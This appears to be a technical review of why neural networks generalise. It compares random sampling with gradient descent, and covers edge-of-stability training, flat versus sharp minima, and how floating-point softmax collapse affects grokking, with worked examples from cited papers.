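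Without g, the walk would spend nearly all its time in the cells that hold the most networks. Each visit to a cell raises its g, which makes another visit less likely and pushes the walk toward cells with fewer networks. If one cell holds a million times as many networks as another, the walk visits them equally often only when the first cell's g is a million times larger. So when the visits are even, the values of g have the right ratios, and shrinking f makes them more precise.

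Pakman and colleagues limited the grid to networks with at most five training mistakes and to a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. They split that range among several walkers, which ran on separate GPUs and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours, or nearly 27 days.

The number of networks with no training mistakes at each test accuracy falls steeply on both sides of the peak, so one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy in percent for a random draw, gradient descent on all the images at once, and stochastic gradient descent, in that order.

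| Training images | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
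| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Training beat random drawing in every comparison, but its lead shrank as the data grew. Full gradient descent was ahead by an average of 26.8 points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

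Whether the lead shrinks depends partly on how you measure it, because two accuracies that are both rising towards 100% have to get closer. Measured by errors, the relative advantage of training grew on MNIST, where the random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank, as the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. Even in percentage points, the lead of stochastic gradient descent widened slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases.

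Data size also can't be the whole explanation for the earlier conflict. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for random networks in separating points on intertwined spirals with only 40 training points, close to the range where Peleg and Hein found the opposite. A forerunner of Yang and colleagues' work, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), had also found very high test accuracy at the peak on a spiral task. The size of the network may matter as much. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had about 1.4 weights per training image, while the base network of Pakman and colleagues had 127 even with 600 images. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the advantage of random networks shrank as the network got wider and was gone at a width of 1,000.

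Full gradient descent has no sampling noise, yet it was more accurate in 16 of the 18 cases in the table. This rules out some researchers' explanation that the sampling noise in stochastic gradient descent steers training towards good networks.

Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that people don't ordinarily train networks with weights of +1 and −1. Gradient descent can't take small steps between two values, so they used BinaryConnect, which adds the updates to a real-valued copy of the weights and computes with only the signs, much as mixed-precision training keeps a master copy in fp32. Two-valued weights also have a fixed size. In ordinary training the weights can grow, and this growth drives the maximum-margin results, so a network without it may give a poor idea of how large the algorithm's bias usually is.

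### Wide and deep products of matrices

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) used proofs instead of counting, and studied a much simpler kind of network. The task, matrix factorisation, is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. The network is a product of d matrices, and its width k is their inner dimension.

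Suppose a table has the rows (2, 4) and (3, ?). Any number could fill the gap, but if the table has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the number must be 6.

With two matrices and k = 1, every product has rank one, so every draw that fits the three known numbers gives 6 for the missing one. As k grows, each entry becomes a sum of more random products, and the entries approach independent bell curves. In the limit, the known entries carry no information about the missing one. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the network is wide, random draws that fit the data do no better than draws that ignore it, up to a difference of order 1/√k. Gradient descent often finds low-rank solutions to such problems, so the choice of algorithm clearly matters here.

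Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product comes close to rank one at any width. If the true table has rank one, a random draw that fits the measurements will probably be nearly right. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure is at most of order 1/d, and confirmed both trends in experiments on 5 × 5 matrices.

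Image classifiers don't follow the same pattern. In Peleg and Hein's tests, extra width left the accuracy of random networks about the same and extra depth reduced it. In the counts by Pakman and colleagues, extra width helped slightly in five of six cases and extra depth had mixed effects. In the theorem, depth helps because it makes a particular kind of answer more common and the true answer is of that kind. There's no reason to expect this for every data set, which probably explains why the image classifiers differ.

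### Simple functions take up more room

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, but some functions have far more such settings than others. Networks with randomly drawn weights tend to compute simple functions. This tendency, called the architecture's simplicity bias, exists before any training.

A proof in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows where the extra room comes from. A small ReLU network that computes the right function can be hidden inside a larger one. For example, if each layer of the larger network has 100 neurons, 10 of them can reproduce the small network, and the other 90 can have strongly negative constant terms so that they always output zero. Between two such layers, the 100 weights among the working neurons must stay near their original values, and the 900 weights from working neurons to silent ones must stay small. The remaining 9,000 weights multiply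 zeros, so they can take any value. One small network therefore accounts for an enormous volume of large ones, while a function that needs all 100 neurons leaves no such freedom.

Madhow and Wang then drew weights uniformly from those that fit the data in a network of width W and depth D. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the random network's error rate on new examples is at most on the order of wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithms and constants. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 4, the bound is small only if n is much larger than 80,000, which is a lot of examples but far below the network's roughly 3 million weights. The bound gets worse as W grows, consistent with the theorem on wide products.

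The proof also allows for wrong labels, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least of order W times that share. At a width of 1,000, the bound is therefore useless unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang admit that nobody could use this method to train a network. They study it because an algorithm with no bias of its own isolates the effect of the architecture. Earlier proofs of the same kind covered only weights from a finite list of values. Computers store weights as values from such a list, so in this respect the earlier proofs are closer to the computed network.

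Pakman and colleagues describe the same effect using p, the probability that one random draw computes the target function. Guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it behaves roughly like a search through a list of 1/p candidate functions. Picking a good candidate from such a list takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/p). If p is one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, and 1,000 examples reduce the error to the order of 1.4%. Simple functions have a larger p, so guess and check learns them from fewer examples.

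On this view, large volume is a result of simplicity bias, not a separate cause of generalisation. Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a fundamental explanation. Whether a network generalises depends on the correct labels of examples outside the training set, but the region of weights that fit the training set doesn't depend on those labels. The points with a tell-tale in Experiment I of Thesing and colleagues illustrate this. Networks that use the tell-tale generalise if it is the rule you wanted and fail if you wanted the stripes, even though the training points and the volumes are the same in both cases.

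I think that objection is right about the explanation, but researchers can still estimate volume. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 normally and another with an added penalty for doing well on a held-out set of pictures. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalised worse, and by the end of training the region of similar networks around it was smaller. Simplicity bias predicts this, although Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

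They also doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples without bias from everything that fits the data. In the version they favour, the architecture makes simple functions common, and the optimiser only has to reach low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their size. Peleg and Hein's results show that, with very little data, gradient descent departs far from that proportion and does better as a result.

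A preference for simple functions helps only if the intended function is simple. When the training data also fit a simpler, unintended rule, such as "line" instead of "fire truck", random draws may favour that rule as well. A network could then learn a false structure even if gradient descent had no bias of its own.

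## Step size and the solutions gradient descent cannot settle in

Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimiser where the loss curves too sharply for its step size, because each step overshoots the minimiser by more than the last. The step size therefore rules out some solutions that gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, would reach. A random draw can land on any network that fits the training data, however steeply the loss rises around it.

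### Where the threshold comes from

Take a single weight w with the loss sw²/2, where s is the curvature. The minimum is at w = 0 and the slope is sw, so one step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w by

w − η·sw = (1 − ηs)w.

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηs. If η = 0.2 and s = 9, the factor is −0.8. The weight jumps across the minimum at each step, but after 20 steps it is only about 1% as far away as it was at the start. If s = 11, the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is about 38 times farther away. The boundary between these outcomes is s = 2/η, where the factor is −1.

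Near a minimiser, a loss with many weights is roughly quadratic, and the error splits into components along separate directions, each following this rule with its own curvature. The largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent can settle at a minimiser only if the sharpness there is no more than 2/η.

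The threshold selects among minimisers only if they differ in sharpness. For the toy network ax + b with the loss (a + b − 1)²/2, every minimiser has a sharpness of 2, so gradient descent can settle in any of them if the step size is below 1 and in none of them if it is above 1.

### Two weights and a curve of solutions

Multiplying two weights is enough to make the minimisers differ. Suppose a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and must turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The loss is

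L = (xy − 1)²/2.

Every point on the curve xy = 1 is a minimiser, with zero loss. Moving a small distance d from a point (x, y) at right angles to the curve changes xy by about d√(x² + y²), so the loss rises to about (x² + y²)d²/2. The sharpness is therefore x² + y². It is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 2, and grows without limit as one weight becomes much larger than the other.

With the error written as e = xy − 1, the slope of the loss is ey in the x direction and ex in the y direction. Under gradient flow, x² and y² both change at the rate −2exy, so their difference stays constant. Starting from (3.2, 0.3), gradient flow keeps x² − y² at 10.15 and ends at about (3.201, 0.312), where the sharpness is √(10.15² + 4) ≈ 10.35.

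Gradient descent does not conserve the difference. Squaring the two updates and subtracting shows that each step multiplies x² − y² by exactly

1 − η²e².

Every step with an error makes the weights slightly more equal, provided that η²e² is below 1. With a step size of 0.1, the effect is negligible. The threshold is then 20, the error vanishes within a few steps, and the run ends less than 0.0002 below the sharpness that gradient flow reaches. With a step size of 0.2, the threshold is 10, so the run can't settle where gradient flow would:

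| Step | xy | xy one step later | Sharpness if gradient flow took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.043 | 10.35 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 1.082 | 10.33 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 1.151 | 10.29 |
| 30 | 0.771 | 1.234 | 10.16 |
| 40 | 0.746 | 1.247 | 9.92 |
| 50 | 0.824 | 1.165 | 9.73 |
| 60 | 0.907 | 1.086 | 9.66 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 9.64 |

The output alternates between above and below 1, and the swings grow at first, raising the loss from 0.0008 to 0.033 by step 38. These larger errors reduce x² − y² faster, and the run drifts towards flatter solutions. The last column falls below 10 at step 37, after which the swings start to shrink, and the run settles at about (3.087, 0.324).

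Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, studied the quantity in the last column. They proved that it never increases for networks that multiply together any number of single weights, over a wide range of starting points and step sizes, and they observed it falling steadily in standard image classifiers. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) reports similar flattening in shallow linear networks.

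The run ends clearly below 10 because the swings are close to their largest when the sharpness crosses the threshold, and they keep flattening the solution as they die away. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that simple problems often finish with such a gap, while deep networks finish just below 2/η. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, found a condition under which the gap almost disappears. For a loss l(xy), let

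α = 3(l‴)² − l″·l⁗,

with the derivatives taken at the minimum of l. If α is positive, the step size is small, and the run starts near a minimiser whose sharpness is a little above the threshold, it ends at a sharpness of about 2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α. The plain squared loss has α = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover the run in the table.

Gradient descent can stay at a solution too sharp to settle in only if it starts exactly there. At the point (4, 0.25), for example, the sharpness is about 16, but the gradient is zero, so a run that starts there never moves. If anything nudges it off the curve, the error at first grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step.

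### The edge of stability

Training a deep network usually raises its sharpness to the threshold of 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using every training example at each step. They found that sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. When they trained an image classifier with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 to remain stable at that peak.

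At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness reached 2/η much earlier. With η = 0.01, the sharpness of one small network reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. The step size caused this spike, unlike the loss spikes that come from rounding. On a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing, but here the run recovered. The loss kept falling overall, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

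They also tested whether the step size was holding the sharpness down. After 6,000 steps at η = 2/200, they cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off near 300. Avoiding the edge is possible but slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay stable, and 1,000 with a larger one.

Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, changes the limit on sharpness. With the standard form and a momentum of 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η. With each method tested, sharpness levelled off at that method's limit. Progressive sharpening is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the loss flattens out as the network's margins grow. The one-weight example behaves the same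 way, since its curvature tends to zero as w grows.

### A smooth path through the oscillations

Gradient flow is a poor model of training at the edge of stability, because it enters regions where gradient descent can't stay. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) proposed a replacement that describes the average path of the oscillating weights.

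Suppose the weights swing around a centre c along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance r from it. If S is the sharpness at the centre, the gradient where the weights are is approximately

∇L(c) + rSu + ½r²∇S(c).

The middle term drives the swing, and it averages to zero because r is positive about as often as it is negative. The last term doesn't cancel, since r² is never negative. An oscillating run therefore reduces both the loss and the sharpness on average, and larger swings push it harder towards flat regions. In the resulting feedback loop, the swings grow when the sharpness exceeds 2/η and push it back down. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings fade and progressive sharpening raises it again.

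Replacing r² by its average σ² gives the central flow:

dc/dt = −η[∇L(c) + ½σ²∇S(c)].

Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, Cohen and colleagues choose the value of σ² that just stops the sharpness from rising. This removes the part of the movement that would increase sharpness, so the path follows the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η. The step size therefore affects both the speed of training and which part of the weight space training can reach.

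For a range of real networks, central flow stayed close to the path of gradient descent over thousands of steps, while gradient flow moved far from that path. Central flow also predicted the size of the swings. It was less accurate at very large step sizes and after large loss spikes, and it lost accuracy more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. It applies only to runs that start below the threshold, so it does not cover the run in the table.

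The derivation is informal, and its key step determines σ² by assuming that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. This matches experiments, but it is also the behavior one would most like to explain. Damian, Nichani and Lee had earlier proved in *Self-Stabilization* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent follows a path constrained in this way. Kreisler and colleagues point out that those conditions fail even for networks as simple as a product of single weights.

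### What the 2026 papers derive, correct and replace

Four papers from 2026 replace, connect or justify central flow, and a fifth asks why training reaches the threshold at all.

Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, lets the threshold emerge from the equations instead of imposing it. The model tracks the centre of the swing, its direction and its half-length r. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, the direction turns towards the greatest curvature, and

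dr/dt = (S − 2/η)r.

Edge flow reproduces the overshoot in sharpness when a run first reaches the edge of stability, whereas central flow smooths it out. But if r is exactly zero, it stays zero and the model becomes gradient flow, so something has to start the oscillation. Marion attributes this to small disturbances such as numerical errors, which would mean that rounding helps start the mechanism that keeps training stable.

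Rounding can also prevent that mechanism from starting. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) mentions the loss hv²/2 − εh as too simple to behave like deep learning. Its sharpness along the valley v = 0 is h, which rises steadily. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.3, the threshold is 6.67. If gradient descent starts at v = 0.1 and h = 1, then by the time h is a little above 3, v is so small that fp64 rounds it to exactly zero. After that, v stays at zero and the sharpness rises forever. In exact arithmetic, v stays nonzero and eventually becomes large again, but only once the sharpness is more than twice the threshold. Berthier fixes the problem by adding a small term that keeps v away from zero.

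Berthier's main result describes a limit in which central flow becomes exact. The loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. As ε shrinks, the swings happen over single steps, the feedback between swings and sharpness over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley, which is the central flow, over about 1/ε steps. The derivation matches terms of equal size without bounding the remainder, and it still assumes that the path stays in the stable region. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

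In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), Regis and Chewi use the same three timescales to connect central flow with their earlier model from *Rod Flow* (2026), which treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Rod flow averages over only individual steps, while central flow also averages over the feedback cycle. They also correct an error that had made rod flow inaccurate as training reached the edge, and extend both models to momentum and Adam.

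Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why runs reach the threshold from so many starting points. The answer starts from an exact identity. If d is one step and κ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, then adding up over the whole run gives

Σ|d|²(2/η − κ) = 2(starting loss − final loss).

If the loss is never negative, the right-hand side can't exceed twice the starting loss. If the sum of the squared step lengths is much larger than that, the average of κ, weighted by squared step length, must be close to 2/η. In the two-weight run, the sum is about 0.74 and the loss falls by only 0.0008, so the weighted average is 9.998. Yet the run settles where the sharpness is 9.64. The identity constrains the curvature along a run's path, which may differ from the curvature where the run stops. It also doesn't force the average to be close to 2/η when the steps shrink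 quickly, as they do at a step size of 0.1.

The most rigorous of these results covers the smallest region, close to the flattest minimisers. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) proves that in this region, gradient descent on a squared loss moves along the set of solutions toward lower sharpness, at a rate proportional to the square of the swing. MacDonald and Vidal repaired a flawed step in an earlier proof for a single training example and extended the result to any number of examples. Their theorem requires a step size close to the largest at which the flattest minimisers are stable, and several conditions on the shape of the loss, which they verify for products of matrices.

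In the two-weight example, that step size is 1. Just below 1, a nearby run quickly settles on a solution that is flat enough but usually not the flattest. At exactly 1, it moves slowly towards (1, 1), and just above 1, it ends up alternating forever between two points on either side of (1, 1). The run in the table uses a step size of 0.2, which is far outside the theorem's range.

### What mini-batches add

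In stochastic gradient descent, the curvature varies from step to step along with the batch of examples. Suppose a minimiser fits every example perfectly, and the curvature of a random batch has mean s and variance v. In one dimension, a step multiplies the average squared error by

(1 − ηs)² + η²v.

This is below 1 only if s + v/s is below 2/η. If half the examples have curvature 2s and the other half have none, then v = s² for batches of one example, and the limit on s falls from 2/η to 1/η. With batches of ten, the limit is about 1.8/η. Mini-batch gradient descent therefore cannot settle in some solutions that full gradient descent can, especially those that are very sensitive to a few examples.

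Real networks show part of this pattern. Cohen and colleagues (2021) reported that under stochastic gradient descent, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Nobody yet has a central flow for stochastic gradient descent that works throughout training.

With very small steps, noise may not affect which solution training reaches. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that are trained on each example only once and have a continuous family of perfect solutions. Training consistently reached the solution closest to its starting weights, because the equations conserve a quantity that plays the same role as x² − y² under gradient flow. Once a network fits every possible example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so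 no noise remains to move the weights along the family.

### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Many researchers think flat minimisers do better on new data. The idea dates from the 1990s. The usual evidence is that smaller batches often lead to both flatter solutions and higher test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks out flat regions, also improves accuracy on many tasks. But neither result shows that flatness is the cause, because changing the batch size or the algorithm changes other things too.

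Sharpness alone can't explain how well a network generalises. In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) have sharpness 2 and about 16, but both return their input unchanged, so they perform identically on all data. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next by it likewise changes the sharpness but not the function. Any link between sharpness and generalisation must therefore depend on which weights training tends to reach for a given function, or on a measure of sharpness that corrects for such rescaling.

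Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume around a solution instead of its sharpness. Volume is related to sharpness but depends on all directions rather than one. From each trained network they moved in 500 random directions, scaled to reduce the rescaling problem, until the training loss passed a fixed limit. Their first result supports the case for flatness and resembles that of Scherlis and Belrose. Networks trained on extra, wrongly labelled examples still fitted the original data, but they generalised worse than ordinary networks and nearly always had smaller volumes.

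Fan and colleagues then added correctly labelled examples instead. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the larger data sets were far more accurate on new images. But when volume was measured using only the small training set, these better networks had smaller volumes than the networks trained on that set alone. Good solutions that are sharp on the small training set therefore exist, but training on that set doesn't find them. This refutes any general law that flatter is better, but not the rule of thumb for comparing runs on the same data, because the better networks were trained on additional examples.

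Reaching a flat region too early can also harm training. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with a method they designed to take the largest steps at which gradient descent still converges. They proved that, for the squared loss with K classes, the sharpness can't fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. Some runs reached this minimum sharpness and stayed for many steps at nearly stationary points with a high training loss. Capping the step size below K let these runs enter slightly sharper valleys, where they often reached a low training loss and high test accuracy.

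I think the evidence suggests that flatness is often a useful sign of a good solution among those that similar training runs find on the same data, but that minimizing sharpness is a poor goal in itself.

One common explanation of why flatness helps also fits poorly with how computers store weights. According to this explanation, a flat minimum tolerates less precise weights, so it takes fewer bits to describe and should count as simpler. This works if rounding moves every weight by a similar absolute amount, but floating-point rounding moves each weight roughly in proportion to its size. Multiplying x by 4 and dividing y by 4 changes only their exponents, so rounding alters the product xy by the same amount as before, even though the sharpness may be many times higher.

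## A rounding error in the loss that decides whether a network generalises

In the one-weight example, the gradient was exact, and the weight stopped because its updates were too small to change the stored number. In a real run, the computer also rounds earlier, while it calculates the loss, which can turn part of a small but useful gradient into exactly zero. On some small arithmetic tasks, this error determines whether a network only memorises its training examples or goes on to learn the rule behind them.

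### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks on small data sets generated by a fixed rule. A common task of this kind is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers train the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. In some runs, the network gets every training pair right early on, while its test accuracy stays at the level of guessing. Much later, with no change to the data or the method, its test accuracy climbs to 100%. Power and colleagues called this grokking and found that it requires longer training when the training set is smaller.

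A network can fit the training data by memorising the pairs or by learning to add. In grokking, a single run memorises first and learns to add later. With small training sets and the usual classification loss, the later step normally requires weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Without it, the network often memorises the pairs and never learns to add. Several researchers had concluded that generalising depends on keeping the weights small. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found a more mundane obstacle, rounding error in the calculation of the loss.

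### Where the loss rounds to zero

A classifier for addition modulo 113 produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

q_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The cross-entropy loss is −log q_t, where q_t is the softmax probability of the correct class t. Its gradient with respect to the logits is q_t − 1 for the correct class and q_j for every other class j. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero.

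The logit margin m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. The correct class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), as in the one-weight example with m in place of w.

Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large number would overflow. If the correct logit is the largest, it becomes 0 and its exponential becomes 1. The sum of the exponentials is then 1 + exp(−m), which absorption rounds to exactly 1 once exp(−m) is small enough. The computed probability of the correct class is then 1, so the loss and the gradient for that class are both 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero, because the computer never adds 1 to them and floating-point numbers near zero are very finely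 spaced.

Maaz (2026) derives the point at which the correct class's gradient vanishes in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. In a format with b significant bits, half the gap between 1 and the next representable number is 2⁻ᵇ, so the gradient vanishes when m exceeds b × ln 2.

| Format | Margin at which collapse begins | Probability then left for all wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
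| bf16 | 5.545 | about 0.4% |
| fp32 | 16.636 | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| fp64 | 36.737 | about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three classes and the logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The margin is 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3, just past the fp32 threshold. The exact gradients are −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct class and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others. In fp32, the standard software returns 0 for the correct class and the right values for the other two.

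If gradient descent acted directly on these logits with a step size of 1, the margin should grow by 4.57 × 10⁻⁸. After collapse it grows by only a third of that, because the wrong logits still fall but the correct one no longer rises. The sum of the three logits, which should stay constant, falls by 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ at each step.

Changes this small often don't matter with plain gradient descent. Prieto and colleagues observed that, as the gradients shrank, more and more of their updates vanished when added to the weights, as in the one-weight example. This prevented them from demonstrating grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed step size. Adam, however, can turn an error of 10⁻⁸ into a large change in the weights, because it divides by a running average of recent gradients.

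### Generalisation stops when collapse begins

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. At every pass through the data, they measured the share of training examples whose loss had collapsed. When they used 40% of the pairs for training, collapse began before test accuracy had started to rise, and test accuracy never rose. With larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise and then stopped when collapse set in. It stopped earlier with an fp32 softmax than with an fp64 one, and earlier still with fp16.

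The timing fits the explanation, but more precise arithmetic only postpones the problem. With 40% of the pairs, even fp64 wasn't enough. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative.

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class has a probability of only 98% and absorption isn't a danger. With this change, called StableMax, the same network learned to add from the same 40% of the pairs, still without weight decay. Its weights grew substantially as it learned, so generalising doesn't require the weights to shrink.

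StableMax also changes the loss that the network learns to minimise, so its success doesn't prove that the ordinary loss would lead to generalisation if a computer calculated it correctly. It isn't a good general replacement either, because it did worse in tests on more ordinary tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.3% to 65.9%, and the share of words that were among a language model's top five guesses fell from 60.5% to 51.9%.

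In another test, they removed the correct class's gradient from pass 6,000 onwards in a network that was on its way to generalising. The network's progress stopped, much as it does under collapse. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of that gradient, because they removed it by multiplying the correct logit by zero, which also changes the probabilities of the wrong classes and hence their gradients.

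Margins get large enough to collapse because, once a network has memorised its training data, it can lower the loss by making all its logits bigger. Doubling every logit makes the network more confident without changing its answers. In many networks, scaling up the weights also scales up the logits. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They then built an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A small transformer trained with this optimiser and without weight decay on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay after memorisation.

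This also suggests a simpler role for weight decay. It pulls the weights back along the direction the loss pushes them, which keeps the margins below the threshold and lets the rest of the gradient improve the network. The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues encoded each number as 14 random bits instead of a list of 113 entries with a single 1, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

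### Gradients that no longer add up to zero

Softmax collapse also explains an odd pattern in long training runs. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with Adam on division modulo a prime number, without weight decay. It had memorised the training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps. Long after memorisation, the last layer's weights went through repeated cycles. In each cycle, the weights grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and then the weights levelled off. Without regularisation, grokking happened almost only when these spikes occurred.

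Thilak and colleagues suspected that the spikes occurred when the weights grew until the loss curved too sharply for the optimiser, causing the weights to jump. That would relate the spikes to the edge of stability. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced the spikes to rounding instead. They kept the weights in fp32 and calculated only the loss in fp64, and the spikes disappeared.

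Their explanation starts in the last layer, which holds one weight vector for each class. To get the logit for class k, the network multiplies that vector by a list of features h, which the earlier layers have computed from the input. The gradient for the vector is h times the gradient of logit k. In exact arithmetic the logit gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the weight vectors, W̄. After collapse they add up to r, the total probability of the wrong classes. With K classes, step size η and average features h̄, one step then makes these changes:

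W̄ → W̄ − (ηr/K) h̄

h̄ → h̄ − ηr W̄

The first change pushes W̄ away from h̄, and the second pushes h̄ away from W̄. Once the two point in opposite directions, each makes the other longer, and both grow exponentially, by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K at every step. Liu and colleagues call this growth numerical feature inflation. Their proof assumes that all the examples in a class have nearly the same features, that r hardly changes, and that training can move the features as freely as it moves the weights.

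With plain gradient descent, this loop would be too slow to notice. For ten classes, a step size η of 0.001 and r = 10⁻⁸, W̄ and h̄ would take about 2 × 10¹¹ steps to double. But Adam multiplies gradients that have long been tiny by up to η/ε, where ε is a small constant in its denominator that prevents division by zero. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this factor is 100,000, and the doubling time falls to about 2,200 steps. Liu and colleagues checked this by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent with a step size of 100,000 as soon as the loss reached zero. A spike appeared at about the same point as before, but this time the run never recovered.

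The inflation causes a spike indirectly. Examples with a smaller margin have a larger r, so their features move faster and the examples of a class spread apart. Eventually a few margins drop back below the threshold, and the correct class's gradient returns at about 10⁻⁷. Adam's running average still reflects a period when gradients were around 3 × 10⁻⁹, so Adam takes a much larger step than usual and the network's answers become almost random.

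Liu and colleagues calculated that this step should change each weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The changes they measured had two sharp peaks, at plus and minus that value, whereas typical changes before the spike were 10⁻⁵. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because with their settings any large gradient that returns suddenly after a long absence would change a weight by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, whatever the cause. Their formula also predicts changes of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ before the spike, over 20 times what they measured.

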